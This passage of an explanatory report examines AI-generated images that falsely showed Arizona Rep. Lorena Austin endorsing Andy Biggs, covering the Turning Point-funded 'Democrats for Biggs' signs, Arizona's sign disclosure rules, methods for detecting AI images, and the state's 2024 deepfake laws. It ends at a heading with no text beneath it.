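# The "Demócratas por Biggs" images and Arizona state Rep. Lorena Austin's deepfake complaint

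## What was posted, and how did Lorena Austin and the others respond?

In early September 2026, two activists from the conservative group Turning Point posted AI-generated images on social media. The images showed a person who looked like Lorena Austin, a Democratic member of the Arizona House of Representatives, posing with signs for Andy Biggs, the Republican candidate for governor. The signs read "Demócratas por Biggs", Spanish for "Democrats for Biggs". Austin replied that the images were fake and threatened to sue. The posts later disappeared, and the Biggs campaign denied any connection to them. Also in September, signs with the same slogan went up around Phoenix, paid for by a Turning Point political committee.

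### Terms

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Synthetic media is a wider term for any image, video or sound that AI made or substantially altered, whether or not it shows a real person. A false endorsement is material that makes a person or group appear to support a candidate they do not support. It can be made without AI, for example as a printed sign or a forged letter. A political action committee, or PAC, is an organisation that raises and spends money to influence elections and must register and report.

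Arizona's Senate Bill 1359, a 2024 law, covers deepfakes in election communications. According to AGORA's *Arizona SB 1359 (Deepfakes in Election Communications)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, it defines synthetic media as digitally manipulated images, audio or video that create a realistic but false impression. A "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" is synthetic media intended to mislead people about a candidate's actions or statements. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "deepfake" because it covers only media that is intended to mislead and concerns a candidate.

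### The people and organisations

Since January 2023, Austin has represented Legislative District 9, which covers West Mesa and a small part of Tempe. They are the first openly nonbinary member of the Arizona Legislature, according to Copper Courier's profile *Lorena Austin comes from a family of activists*. Like most English-language coverage of Austin, the profile uses "they".

Little in Austin's record suggests they would endorse a Republican. When immigration agents began detaining people at courthouses, Austin joined protesters outside the downtown Phoenix courthouse, observed hearings and used social media to warn people about the agents' activities. In 2023 Austin gave widely shared testimony against Senate Bill 1001, which would have restricted the use of students' preferred pronouns in schools. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it. In 2025 she vetoed another bill Austin had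 opposed, which would have put a strict definition of biological sex into state law. Austin was on the same side of both bills as Hobbs, whom Biggs wanted to unseat. Austin also told Copper Courier that "MAGA Party Republicans have made homophobia part of their platform".

District 9's registered voters are split almost evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and many of its residents are Hispanic. So a voter who did not recognise Austin or know their views could find it plausible that a Mesa Democrat would hold a Spanish-language sign for a Republican.

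Biggs is a member of the US House of Representatives. He won the Republican primary for governor and went on to face Hobbs in the general election, according to a News From The States survey that includes him among candidates with a history of promoting election conspiracy theories. Two of Turning Point's political arms, Turning Point Action and Turning Point PAC, hosted his campaign launch in May 2025, according to Small (2026) in *Sham support*, an Arizona Mirror newsletter.

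"Turning Point" is loose shorthand for several linked bodies:

- Turning Point USA is the parent organisation, a conservative political nonprofit aligned with Donald Trump and best known for its work with young people.
- Turning Point Action is its campaign arm, in the description of Arizona Agenda's *The MAGA Democrat*.
- Turning Point PAC is its political action committee. The Arizona branch, Turning Point PAC - Arizona, paid for the printed signs.

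News reports often use the parent's name for all of these organizations. The fullest account of the images, Gomez (2026), *Turning Point USA is Behind the "Democrats for Biggs" Signs*, names Turning Point USA in its headline but the PAC in its text. (Lorenzo Gomez reports for Lookout, an Arizona news outlet with a queer readership.) Gomez describes the two people who posted the images only as "Turning Point activists", which could mean employees of one of these organizations or volunteers with no formal role.

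### The posts

Gomez, writing on 18 September, places the posts "earlier this month" and links to an 8 September report by KJZZ, a Phoenix public radio station, on Turning Point activists using fake posts to claim that Democrats were backing Biggs. The images therefore went up between 1 and 8 September. The posts were gone by 18 September.

Accounts differ on how many images there were. Gomez writes of "photos" of a single AI-generated image and then of "images" that Austin disowned. Rummel and Barchenger write of "images" in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*, an Arizona Republic report that the Arizona Daily Star in Tucson ran on 11 September. Swarner (2026) mentions one photo in *There’s a problem with these ‘Democrats for Biggs’ signs*, a short Copper Courier item from the end of the month. Two activists sharing the same picture, or close variants of it, would fit all three accounts.

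It is also unclear whether the posts named Austin. Gomez writes only that the image "looked very similar to" the lawmaker, while Swarner writes that the photo was posted "claiming a progressive lawmaker was on board". If Swarner is paraphrasing a caption, the activists told their followers that the person in the picture was a legislator, and the resemblance was deliberate. But the phrase may be Swarner's summary of what the picture implied. A caption with Austin's name would make the image clearly a deepfake and a false endorsement. Without one, the activists could say that they had posted a picture of an invented Democrat who happened to look like a real one. That defence would be weak if the likeness was close, but Austin would then have to show that viewers thought the picture was of them.

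These accounts also do not establish which platforms carried the posts, what the captions said, how many people saw the posts, or what day they came down. They do not identify who made the images, and the creators may not have been the people who posted them.

### The replies

Austin quickly denied being the person in the images, citing the results of AI-image detectors, and threatened to sue Turning Point PAC for misusing their identity, Gomez reports. The posts came from two activists, but the committee later paid for signs with the same slogan, which suggests that the posts and the signs were part of one effort. It does not show that the committee ordered the images or knew of them in advance.

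News outlets handled Austin's denial differently. The headline of Rummel and Barchenger's report attributes the word "deepfakes" to Austin. Gomez and Swarner state as fact that AI generated the picture, and Swarner adds that Austin never posed for it. The Arizona Agenda, a political newsletter, was openly scornful in its 9 September issue, *Can Nez really win?* (L'Heureux, 2026), whose subheading reads in part "deepfakes for Biggs is a sad campaign".

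The Biggs campaign told KJZZ that the posts were "not connected in any way to our campaign". In the quoted statement, the campaign did not concede that the images were fake or criticise the people who posted them. Turning Point helped launch Biggs's campaign, which makes the group an ally of the candidate but is not evidence that his staff were involved in the posts.

It is not clear whether the two activists or Turning Point ever explained the images. Gomez calls the posts "now-deleted" but doesn't specify whether the activists or a platform removed them, so their removal can't be taken as an admission.

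### The election

Biggs and Hobbs competed for the governorship in Arizona's election on 3 November 2026. The reports on the images and the signs all date from September, so they do not include the result. Copper Courier did not mention in its profile of Austin whether they were seeking another term.

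## Who paid for the "Democrats for Biggs" signs, and were Democrats behind them?

Turning Point PAC - Arizona paid for the signs. No current Democrat has been identified as an organiser, and the people promoted online as Democrats for Biggs had left the party years earlier.

### The signs

By 18 September 2026, ten days after the first news report on the AI image of Austin, blue signs with the slogan, some in English and some in Spanish, stood along roads across Greater Phoenix. Gomez places them in South Phoenix, Laveen, Mesa and Chandler, based on photos and accounts that residents posted on Reddit. One Chandler user, whose post drew hundreds of comments, claimed to have seen them at nearly every intersection on a morning commute. That suggests a large print run, but it is one driver's impression, and the number of signs is unknown. Austin's district lies mostly in Mesa, so some of Austin's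 constituents probably drove past them.

The signs identified their funder, Turning Point PAC - Arizona, only in the "paid for by" disclosure, which Gomez calls the fine print below the slogan. They did not name any Democratic supporters.

Other outlets soon repeated the finding, but they relied on the same investigation. Small ran Gomez's opening paragraphs in the Arizona Mirror's newsletter, and Swarner credited Lookout's reporting. Still, anyone could check who paid by reading a sign, so the evidence for that doesn't come from Gomez alone.

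### Turning Point's stake in the race

When Turning Point launched a political committee for Arizona, it said its first challenge was to replace Hobbs with Biggs, according to ABC15's *Turning Point USA launches new political action committee focusing on AZ*. Biggs has said that Charlie Kirk, Turning Point USA's co-founder, recruited him to run.

By 30 October, Turning Point had spent more than $18 million to elect Biggs, according to *Andy Biggs says Charlie Kirk recruited him to run for Arizona governor* (Barchenger, 2026). Biggs said the money would not influence his decisions. The figure covers Turning Point's whole effort for Biggs, and it is unclear how much went to the signs. Biggs lost the election, according to *Arizona Republican says Turning Point should be disbanded after $18M ad blitz* (Diamantakos, 2026).

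More than one Turning Point committee was active in Arizona. The *Verified Complaint Under the Voters' Right to Know Act* (May 2026) concerns spending in support of Biggs by a committee registered simply as Turning Point PAC, and describes it as legally distinct from the committee in earlier complaints. Gomez gives the full name of the signs' funder, so his account is the best guide to which committee paid.

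### Were any Democrats involved?

The slogan makes it easy to confuse three claims: that signs reading "Democrats for Biggs" went up, that Democrats organised them, and that some Democratic voters supported Biggs.

Nobody disputes that the signs went up, but nothing supports the claim that Democrats organised them. Gomez found that a Turning Point committee paid for them and that the supporters promoted online were former registered Democrats who had changed their affiliation years before. Naming one current Democrat would have been the easiest way to answer the charge that the group was a sham.

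It is unclear how Turning Point justified the slogan. The former Democrats suggest a possible defence, that people who grew up in the party or voted for it for decades may still think of themselves as Democrats in some sense. But political groups commonly call such people "former Democrats", which is honest and short enough for a sign. Arizona also registers voters by party, so its records show whether someone is registered as a Democrat.

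Small's newsletter goes further than this evidence, with a heading that says no "Democrats for Biggs" movement exists. That is a fair conclusion if "movement" means an organised group of current Democrats. Some Democrats almost certainly voted for Biggs, though, because in any statewide election some registered members of each party vote for the other party's candidate.

Even good polls can only roughly estimate how many Democrats supported Biggs. Suppose a poll reaches 800 Arizona voters, of whom 240 are Democrats. If 5% of those Democrats choose Biggs, that is 12 people. The margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Any share in that range would fit the slogan in its weakest sense, that some Democrats were for Biggs, but would not show who had organised the signs.

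### How large the fine print must be

Arizona law requires most sponsors of political signs to identify themselves, but it does not require the signs to be accurate. Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-925. Advertising and fundraising disclosure statements*, any organisation that pays for an advertisement must print "paid for by" and its name, and must state whether a candidate authorised the spending. Individuals are exempt, so a Democrat who paid for a homemade "Democrats for Biggs" sign would not have to put a name on it.

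A PAC must also name the three other PACs that gave it the most, if their contributions exceed $20,000 in the election cycle, and state the percentage of its contributors who come from outside Arizona. On a sign, its disclosure must be at least 10% of the sign's height, or 4.8 inches on a sign 48 inches high. For other organisations, the minimum is 4%, or just under 2 inches on the same sign.

The 4% minimum once applied to PACs too, according to an Arizona State Senate bill summary. *Campaign Ads Will Require Disclosure Of Non-Arizona Donors* (Jones, 2021) reported that Governor Doug Ducey, a Republican, signed the higher figure into law in May 2021 as part of Senate Bill 1714. Every Republican legislator and one Democrat, Representative Aaron Lieberman, backed the bill. Supporters wanted more transparency about outside money. Critics replied that the out-of-state share changes with every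 new contribution, which would confuse campaigns. The statute addresses this by fixing the percentage when the committee produces the advertisement, so a later donation does not make a sign unlawful.

The statute is less clear about what has to be 4.8 inches high on a 48-inch sign. For television, it sets a minimum height for the letters, but for signs it sets one for "the disclosure". On a strict reading, each letter must be 4.8 inches tall. On a looser one, only the whole block of text must be, so a disclosure spread over three lines could have letters no taller than 1.6 inches. The outcome of a complaint about size could depend on which reading the authorities adopt.

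The statute also exempts social media messages, so section 16-925 did not require a "paid for by" line on the activists' posts about Austin, although it did require one on street signs with the same slogan.

### The complaints

On 21 September, *Complaints filed against Turning Point's 'Democrats for Biggs' campaign signs* (Beck, 2026), from the television station ABC15, reported that the Arizona Secretary of State's Office had received complaints about both the English and the Spanish signs. Four days later, *The GOP’s sign shenanigans* (L'Heureux, 2026), in the Arizona Agenda, reported that a complaint alleged the "paid for by" disclosure was too small. L'Heureux wrote that a different body, the Arizona Clean Elections Commission, would rule on it.

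The Secretary of State is the more likely of the two. L'Heureux's sentence about the complaint links to Beck's report, so both journalists were probably describing the same filings. Turning Point PAC - Arizona also files its campaign finance reports with the Secretary of State. The requirement that a PAC's disclosure fill a tenth of a sign comes from section 16-925, whereas the Commission's separate rule, *Arizona Regulations § R2-20-805 Disclaimers*, sets a lower minimum.

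| | Section 16-925 (state statute) | R2-20-805 (Commission rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum height of a PAC's disclosure on a sign | 10% | 4% |
| On a 48-inch sign | 4.8 inches | 1.92 inches |
| Donors to name | The three PACs that gave most, if above $20,000 | The three largest original donors, if above $5,000 |
| Out-of-state percentage | Required | Not required |

A disclosure 3 inches high on a 48-inch sign would therefore satisfy the Commission's size rule but violate the statute. A complaint that Turning Point's disclosure was less than a tenth of the sign's height would have had to rely on the statute.

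The confusion is understandable, because the Commission was already handling complaints about Turning Point. It enforces the Voters' Right to Know Act, which Arizona voters passed in 2022 to end anonymous election spending. Raw Story's *Charlie Kirk's Turning Point USA hit with accusations it violated election law* reports that groups spending at least $50,000 on a statewide campaign must disclose whose money they are using. Raw Story also reported that a student-led Democratic PAC had accused Turning Point's political arm of hiding the donors behind its campaign for Biggs. The May 2026 complaint went to the Commission under the same act.

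An IT engineer named Logvin filed a third complaint. He objected to Turning Point's signs in a different race, for the board of the Salt River Project, a Phoenix-area power and water utility. Logvin told the Arizona Agenda that the signs prompted him to look up the rules, and he then accused Turning Point Action and Turning Point PAC of failing to disclose their donors.

All of these earlier complaints are about where Turning Point's money came from, while the September complaint L'Heureux describes is about whether people could read the name of the committee that spent it. It is unclear who filed the September complaints or how they ended.

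Even a ruling against Turning Point would have had little practical effect. L'Heureux wrote that the worst outcome was a fine and that the signs would stay up. Section 16-925 does not authorize removing signs. Six weeks remained before the election, and a committee backed by an operation that spent $18 million could treat a modest fine as part of the cost of printing. A larger disclosure would still have mattered to voters, since nothing else on the sign showed that the message did not come from Democrats.

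### Why the slogan itself is lawful

The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech strongly protects the content of campaign signs. Gregg Leslie, executive director of Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic, told L'Heureux that the only requirement for such signs is to disclose who paid for them. "It's messy, but it's part of democracy," Leslie said, adding that this is something "we don't really want to regulate that much".

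The case for this view is that someone would have to decide which slogans are true, and in an election that would be a state official, perhaps one who is on the ballot or owes a job to someone who is. "Democrats for Biggs" would be hard to judge. It could mean that a group of Democrats exists, that some Democrats like Biggs, or that Democrats ought to vote for him. The first is false on the available evidence, the second is almost certainly true, and the third is an opinion. An official who banned the sign would have to pick one of these meanings and punish Turning Point for it.

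A disclosure that voters can't read at 40 miles an hour gives them little help, and "Turning Point PAC - Arizona" means something only to people who already know the group's politics. The size rule makes the funder's name easier to see, but a voter who had never heard of Turning Point could read every word on the sign and still think Democrats had paid for it.

The slogan attributes support to a very large party and, unlike the image of Austin, identifies no one. This difference matters legally because no individual can easily claim that the sign misrepresented them.

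### The Feely signs

Like Turning Point, another Republican group imitated the other side that autumn. In Arizona's 1st Congressional District, the campaign of the Republican nominee, Jay Feely, put up signs that looked as if they came from his Democratic opponent, Amish Shah. The signs used the font and colours of Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist mayor of New York. Feely's campaign disclosed in a tiny line at the bottom that it had paid for them, L'Heureux reported.

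The Biggs signs used the Democratic label to make a Republican look more widely liked, while Feely's signs used Shah's name to make him look further left than he was. Shah had often frustrated fellow Democrats in the Legislature by working with Republicans. His campaign manager, Eve Zhurbinskiy, responded to the signs by citing his endorsements from three police unions and four former Republican legislators. Feely's campaign did not respond to L'Heureux's request for comment. Barrett Marson, a Republican consultant, said he disliked the habit of calling every Democrat a socialist but thought it might be Feely's best way to win.

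Arizona's one-tenth rule would not have made Feely's tiny line any bigger. It applies to PACs, and Feely's own campaign paid for the signs.

Lieberman, the Democrat who had voted for that rule in 2021, was the target of misleading signs when he ran for the state Senate in 2026. A Republican PAC claimed on the signs that he planned to restore "voting rights for violent felons", citing a 2019 bill that did not mention felons and that he had no vote on. The signs listed Airbnb as a top donor. This disclosure did not correct the claim, but it let the director of the Democrats' legislative campaign committee promptly accuse a well-known company of standing behind the message.

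## How can anyone tell that the image was made with AI, and whether it shows Austin?

AI very probably generated the image, and Austin almost certainly did not pose for it. Whoever made it probably meant it to look like Austin, though this is less certain. These points need different evidence, because proof that AI generated a picture does not establish whom it depicts.

Two fact checks about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, show the difference between these questions. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) concluded that AI had generated a supposed security-camera picture. The dispute was only about how the picture was made. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) examined a video of a man, presented as Zyon Lewis, who claimed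 that Talarico had taught him. The real Lewis told the fact checkers that he was not the man in the video. A detector could have shown that the video was synthetic, but not whether the face belonged to Lewis.

### How a generator produces a likeness

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to millions of captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, each guided by the user's written prompt. This process could have produced a picture resembling Austin in three ways.

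The simplest way to make such an image is to edit a real photograph. A user uploads a picture of a person and asks the software to add a sign to their hands or change the background. The face can come through almost unchanged because the generator works from the upload. A case from Illinois became public in the same week as the images of Austin. *GOP rep, Pritzker targeted with AI photo, death threats* (Reed, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker and a Republican state lawmaker had posed with a constituent at a state fair, and that someone allegedly used that photo to create an AI image of the two officials. State legislators have official portraits and appear in many event photos, so a picture of Austin would have been easy to find.

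A user can also ask an image generator for a person by name. This works well for presidents and film stars, whose faces appear with their names many times in the training data, but badly for most state representatives. Some services also refuse requests for real politicians. Some generators can search the web for reference pictures, but that again means working from a real photograph. If the image closely resembled Austin, its maker therefore more likely used an uploaded or retrieved photo than a name alone.

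Finally, the generator may have invented the person. A prompt for a smiling Arizona Democrat with a campaign sign would produce a face that belongs to no real person. Raw Story's *Texas official under fire after deepfaked voter video surfaces* (2026) reports that Daniel Wong, a Republican running for a full term as county judge in Fort Bend County, Texas, posted a campaign video in which AI-generated Black "supporters" praised him for help with groceries and light bills. If those supporters were invented, the video is synthetic media but not a deepfake, although the headline calls it "deepfaked".

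An invented face can resemble a real person by accident. It is unlikely to resemble one particular legislator, but Arizona has 90 legislators and many more local officials, and people would have noticed a resemblance to any well-known Democrat among them. A chance resemblance to one of these Democrats is therefore more likely than a chance resemblance to one particular legislator, though coincidence becomes harder to believe the closer the likeness is.

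The close resemblance that Gomez reports fits all three explanations. A fully generated image would not show Austin in the way a photograph does, because no camera recorded them. The remaining dispute is over whether the maker used Austin's face and whether viewers would think the figure is Austin. Arizona's law defines digital impersonation in its own way, which may not match either test.

### The detectors used on this image

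Gomez does not name the AI-image detectors that Austin cited or give their results. His sentence about them links to KJZZ's report of 8 September, so the results were probably public by then. It is unclear whether Austin, the station or someone else ran the detectors.

To judge these results, a reader needs the tool's name to look up its error rate, and the score to tell a marginal result from a confident one. The reader also needs to know whether the tool examined the file that the activists uploaded, a copy saved from the platform or a screenshot.

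A typical detector works as follows:

1. Its developers collect many real photographs and many AI images, and label each one.
2. They train a neural network to sort the two groups. The network learns from statistical traces that people rarely notice. Generators can leave faint repeating patterns in fine detail, while cameras leave noise from their sensors and traces of the way they reconstruct colour.
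3. For a new image, the network calculates a score, often shown as a percentage.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more AI images but also flags more real ones.

The score is an estimate based on how closely the image resembles the detector's training examples. A score of "92% AI" doesn't mean that 92% of the picture is artificial, nor does it necessarily mean a 92% chance that AI made it. A detector may miss a small change to a real photograph, such as an altered sign. Many phone cameras and editing apps now use AI to sharpen faces or remove noise, so a detector could also correctly find traces of AI in a photo of something that really happened.

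### How often detectors and people are wrong

Detectors do much better on images like those in their training data than on images circulating online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on material that people had encountered on social media or submitted to a detection service during 2024, including 1,975 images. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For images, the AUC was 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks, which would take a detector from 0.95 to about 0.52. Commercial detectors did better, but human forensic analysts outperformed them.

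Ordinary viewers can't reliably identify AI-generated images. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments of single images. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. A detector that Microsoft was developing scored above 95% on a controlled set of pictures.

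An image that shows only a face can be harder to judge. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people, some of them exceptionally good at recognising faces. Without training, people of typical ability identified 31% of AI faces as fake, and the exceptional group identified 41%. Five minutes of instruction on common flaws raised these figures to 51% and 64%. The faces came from an older type of generator, and newer software leaves fewer of the flaws covered in the training.

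None of these studies tested the image of Austin or the tools used on it, and a detector's performance on images from 2024 generators is weak evidence of how it would perform on images from September 2026 generators. Still, the studies give reason to distrust an unnamed detector's verdict when it comes without supporting details, and a viewer's confidence that a picture "looks AI".

### What a flag is worth

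The chance that a flagged image is fake depends on both the detector's error rates and how common AI images are among those being checked. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of AI images, wrongly flags 5% of real ones, and checks 1,000 images.

| | Half are AI-made | A tenth are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI images correctly flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Real images wrongly flagged | 25 of 500 | 45 of 900 |
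| Total flagged | 475 | 135 |
| Share of flagged images that are AI-made | About 95% | About 67% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but real images are so much more common in the second that even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes.

This detector flags an AI image 18 times as often as a real one (90 divided by 5), so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is AI-made by 18. Even odds become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1.

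The starting odds that the image of Austin was made with AI should be fairly high, because Austin's record made a genuine endorsement unlikely and image generators were cheap and easy to use. If someone put the chance of AI at 80% before seeing any detector result, a flag from the illustrative detector would raise it to nearly 99%.

A flag is weaker evidence when the image is a poor copy. If compression cut the detection rate to 70% and raised the false alarm rate to 15%, a flag would multiply the odds that the image was made with AI by less than 5, raising the 80% starting estimate to about 95%.

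Austin reportedly used more than one tool, which helps only if the tools make different mistakes. Detectors trained on similar pictures may all misclassify the same photo. Selective reporting can also mislead. If someone ran five independent detectors on a genuine photo, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there would be a 23% chance that at least one flagged it. Readers therefore need to see all the results, including the negative ones. There is no indication that Austin left any out, but the reported evidence is too limited to rule it out.

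### Watermarks

A watermark can give a firmer answer because its detector looks for a signal that somebody deliberately put there. Google's SynthID, a prominent example, uses two neural networks for images, trained together. One makes small changes to pixels across the picture, too faint for people to see, and the other learns to recognise the resulting pattern. During training, Google crops, resizes and compresses the marked pictures so that the pattern will survive ordinary handling.

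*SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way by October 2025. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to upload an image to Google's Gemini app and ask whether it carries the signal.

A match would be strong evidence that a Google AI tool generated or edited the picture. It would not identify the user or the person shown, and it would not prove that the scene was false, since someone could have used the same tool to adjust the lighting in a genuine photo. Finding no match would mean much less, because the maker could have used another company's generator or an open model with no watermark, or could have damaged the signal on purpose.

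Popular generators such as Gemini and Grok automatically add watermarks to content they create or alter, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Arizona candidates turn to AI to generate campaign content* (2026). Its example is a video by John Kavanagh, the state Senate's Republican majority leader, which shows him as a Ghostbuster and his primary opponent as a "bathroom spirit". The video has a Gemini mark in its bottom right corner. Anyone can crop out a visible mark like this, whereas a SynthID signal runs through the whole picture.

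It is unclear whether anyone checked the image of Austin for a hidden watermark. Checking would have been easy, and finding one would have been better evidence of AI use than the detector results.

### Provenance data

Content Credentials are a common form of provenance data. They follow a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. The software does not estimate anything from the look of the picture but checks a signed record attached to the file:

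1. When a camera or generator creates an image, it writes a record of the device or program, the time and any use of AI.
2. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the image data change, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key. The matching public certificate identifies who issued the signature.
4. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries a history of changes.
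5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. A mismatch means that somebody altered the image or the record after signing.

Valid credentials from an AI generator would be very good evidence that the image came from that generator. Valid credentials from a camera would be good evidence that the image is a photograph, although someone could photograph an AI image on a screen. Missing credentials are weak evidence either way, because many cameras and programs never add them and many platforms remove them.

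The handling that images normally get on social media affects the three methods differently:

| | Screenshot | Compression | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-image detector | Changes fine detail, so scores become less reliable | Can erase faint traces or add misleading ones | Leaves less of the image to examine |
| Hidden watermark | Often survives | Often survives, but heavy compression can destroy it | Often survives unless only a small part remains |
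| Provenance data | Lost, because the screenshot is a new file | Often lost when a platform makes its own copy | Lost or broken unless the editing program records the crop |

Some systems store a copy of an image's credentials online and link it to the image through a watermark, so that the credentials can be recovered if they are lost. This helps only if the software used to make the image took part in the system from the start.

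Deleting the posts made the image harder to check, because the copies other people saved had already passed through a platform and many were probably screenshots. The activists, or whoever sent them the picture, may still have the original file. The maker's account with the image generator may also contain the prompt and any photo they uploaded.

### The evidence beyond the software

Austin's denial is the most direct evidence about whether they posed with the sign, because Austin would know. It is weaker evidence that the image was made with AI, because Austin could also truthfully deny being in an ordinary photograph of a lookalike. The detector results help rule out that possibility.

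Austin also had a reason to deny a genuine photo, because posing for Biggs would have angered fellow Democrats. But a false denial would have been risky, because anyone with the real photo could have challenged it by releasing the original file, naming the place or finding a witness. There is no sign that the activists did so. The Biggs campaign distanced itself from the posts, although a sitting Democratic legislator's support would have been worth advertising.

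A case from Oregon shows why journalists should not simply accept a claim that something is fake. On 19 October 2026, the Oregon Journalism Project reported that a viral video of an upside-down American flag behind Nafisa Fai was a deepfake. Fai, a Washington County commissioner running for county chair, had appeared at an event in Minneapolis. The reporters had interviewed her, and a campaign supporter had given them a different video showing the flag upright.

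Readers noticed that the pictures conflicted. Oregon Journalism Project's *Editor's Note, October 20* explains that the newsroom obtained more images, found that the flag really had been upside down and withdrew the story the next day. A caption in The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) describes the right-side-up image that the newsroom published, the supposed proof of a deepfake, as manipulated. Politicians can benefit from dismissing genuine evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend, but the newsroom did not say in its retraction that Fai knew the supporter's footage was misleading.

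Independent pictures of the same event settled the Oregon dispute. That method is hard to apply to the image of Austin, which has no known date or location and may show an event that never happened. But Austin's case has an advantage over Fai's, because Austin's claim was about their own conduct and fitted their political record, while the Oregon newsroom relied on footage from a candidate's supporter.

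The deletions are weak evidence that the image was fake, because people with a genuine photo of a surprising endorsement would have had good reason to keep it online. But someone might also delete a genuine photo because of a threatened lawsuit, and a platform may have removed the posts.

The sign in the picture is poor evidence that the picture is fake, because real signs went up that month. Beck's report on the complaints included a photo of one in Spanish. Gomez suggests that readers might recognise the printed sign from the AI image. If the designs matched closely, the maker may have given the generator the artwork or a photo of a real sign. The maker could then have had early access to the design, but only if the image came before the signs were public, and it is unknown when the first sign went up.

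Visible errors would suggest that the image was made with AI, but their absence would prove little. Older generators often produced extra fingers and garbled lettering, and would have struggled with a long Spanish slogan containing an accent. Current generators usually get hands and lettering right. An analyst can still look for shadows that imply different light sources or straight lines that do not meet where perspective requires. It is unclear whether anyone found such errors in the image of Austin. In their summary, Rummel and Barchenger attribute the claim that the image is fake to Austin and do not mention a flaw.

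A source photograph would be the best evidence. If a reverse image search, which looks online for pictures with similar content, found a photo of Austin with the same expression, clothes and lighting but no sign, it would show that somebody had altered a real picture and that the face was Austin's. A forensic analyst would still have to establish whether the change was made with AI or ordinary editing software. No such photograph is known to have surfaced, so the case that the image was made with AI is strong but depends on unpublished detector results and on how unlikely a genuine endorsement was.

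The evidence that the maker copied Austin's likeness is the resemblance, which both Austin and Gomez thought was close. A chance likeness to a Democrat from Mesa would be quite a coincidence in a picture about Democrats backing Biggs. It is still possible, but a caption naming Austin, the maker's prompt or an uploaded photo could rule it out.

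## Did the posts break Arizona's laws on election deepfakes?

The public evidence does not show that the posts broke either of Arizona's two laws on election deepfakes, both from 2024. The disclosure law requires a label on certain deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election. It covers the posts only if Austin was on the ballot and the person who posted the image had also made it, intending to damage Austin's reputation. The impersonation law lets people ask a court to declare that an image does not really show them, but it does not ban anything. Austin had a fairly good case for such a declaration. Neither law would have let a judge order the activists to take the image down.

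### The text of the two laws

House Bill 2394, the impersonation bill, became law on 21 May 2024, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Arizona House of Representatives' official summary, *HB 2394*, records final votes of 57 to 0 in the House and 29 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Hobbs approved Senate Bill 1359, the disclosure bill, on 29 May.

Both bills added a "section 16-1023" to Arizona's statutes. The impersonation law kept that number, and the disclosure law is now section 16-1024. The disclosure law's current text, the Arizona Legislature's *16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions*, has the same substance as the enacted version, the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1359* (2024). The main change is that the heading no longer mentions political parties, which legislators had already cut from the bill. No amendment to the impersonation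 law is known from 2025 or 2026, and a July 2026 news report still quoted its original wording.

### Whether the image was a digital impersonation

Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions*, any Arizona citizen can sue, candidate or not, within two years of learning about the image. Austin therefore had until September 2028. An image is a digital impersonation only if it meets five conditions:

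1. Someone used AI to simulate a person's likeness, or to put it in place of someone else's.
2. The maker intended to deceive viewers or to lead reasonable viewers to think the image was authentic.
3. Reasonable viewers would believe that it accurately showed the person and something the person did.
4. It is not commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression.
5. The person shown neither made it nor agreed to it.

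Under the law, a close resemblance can be enough, even without a caption naming Austin or proof that the maker started from a photo of Austin. If the posts did name Austin in a caption, as Swarner's wording may imply, Austin would have little trouble meeting the first and third conditions.

Without a caption, Austin would have to show that reasonable viewers recognised them in the images. Most Arizonans probably would not recognise a state representative from Mesa, and the law does not specify how many viewers must do so, or whether constituents and colleagues count for more than strangers. It is also unclear whether an image generator can "simulate" someone's likeness by accident. The law requires judges to interpret it narrowly in favour of open discussion of public matters, which would help the activists on both points.

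The condition about deception depends on what the maker intended, so it would not help the activists to say they believed the picture when they posted it. A realistic picture of an endorsement that never happened, with nothing comic about it, is itself some evidence that its maker wanted people to believe it.

The activists' best argument might be that the image was commentary, expressing the view that Hispanic Democrats were turning to Biggs. But almost any political deepfake expresses some view, and if that were enough, the law would not cover the campaign material it was written for. A judge would more likely look for a sign that viewers were meant to take the picture as an argument or a joke rather than as a record of something Austin did.

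Austin would also have to prove either that the publisher did not reasonably tell viewers the image was fake or disputed, or that a reasonable person would not have found the fakery obvious. Accounts of the law often get this test wrong. Taft's *Emergency Act Signed into Law To Prevent Digital Impersonation*, a law firm's summary, says the plaintiff must prove that the fakery *would* be obvious, which is the opposite of the enacted text. Because either fact is sufficient, an unlabelled image meets this requirement even if it is an obvious fake. The law still doesn't cover obvious fakes, because reasonable viewers would not believe them. No account of the Austin posts mentions an AI label, so this part of the case looks easy to prove.

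### Whom Austin could sue

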